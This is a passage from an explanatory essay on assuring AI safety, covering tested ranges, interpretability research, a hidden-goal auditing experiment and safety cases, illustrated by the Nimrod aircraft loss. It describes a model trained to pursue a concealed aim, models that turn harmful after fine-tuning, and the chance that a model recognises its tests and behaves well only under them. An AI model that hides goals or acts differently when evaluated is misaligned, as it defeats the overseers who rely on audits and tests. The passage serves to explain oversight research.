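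The tested range still matters. In a 2025 study, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that a physics-based weather model predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than several learned models did. Records are by definition outside the range of past data. Forecasters know this, so they can give the physics-based model more weight when a forecast approaches a record. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot usually has no list of situations in which to distrust it.

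### Interpretability and safety cases

Another approach, called *interpretability*, is to look for mechanisms inside the finished model. After Betley's experiment, for example, researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that was stronger in models that had turned harmful. They could use the pattern to predict which models would behave badly, and could make the behaviour stronger or weaker by changing the activity. Measuring such a pattern could become a way to detect harmful models long before anyone has a theory of deep learning.

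In another 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This is good evidence that access helps, but weaker evidence for interpretability alone, because the successful teams also had the data and all four knew there was something to find.

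Interpretability cannot yet rule out an unknown flaw. Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the field was still largely qualitative and depended more on human judgement than on mathematical laws. Researchers may find the mechanism behind one failure without finding others, just as understanding paracetamol's effect on the liver did not settle whether it was safe in pregnancy.

Regulators could also require a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. A safety case can combine test results, limits on use, monitoring and a plan for shutting the system down, and it does not need an explanatory theory. The developer also has to state where the system will operate, and so would have to define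 a tested range.

But a safety case depends on its evidence and the people who check it. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case should have identified the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Developers of language models could make a similar mistake by treating a model's good test results as proof of safety when the model may have recognised the tests.
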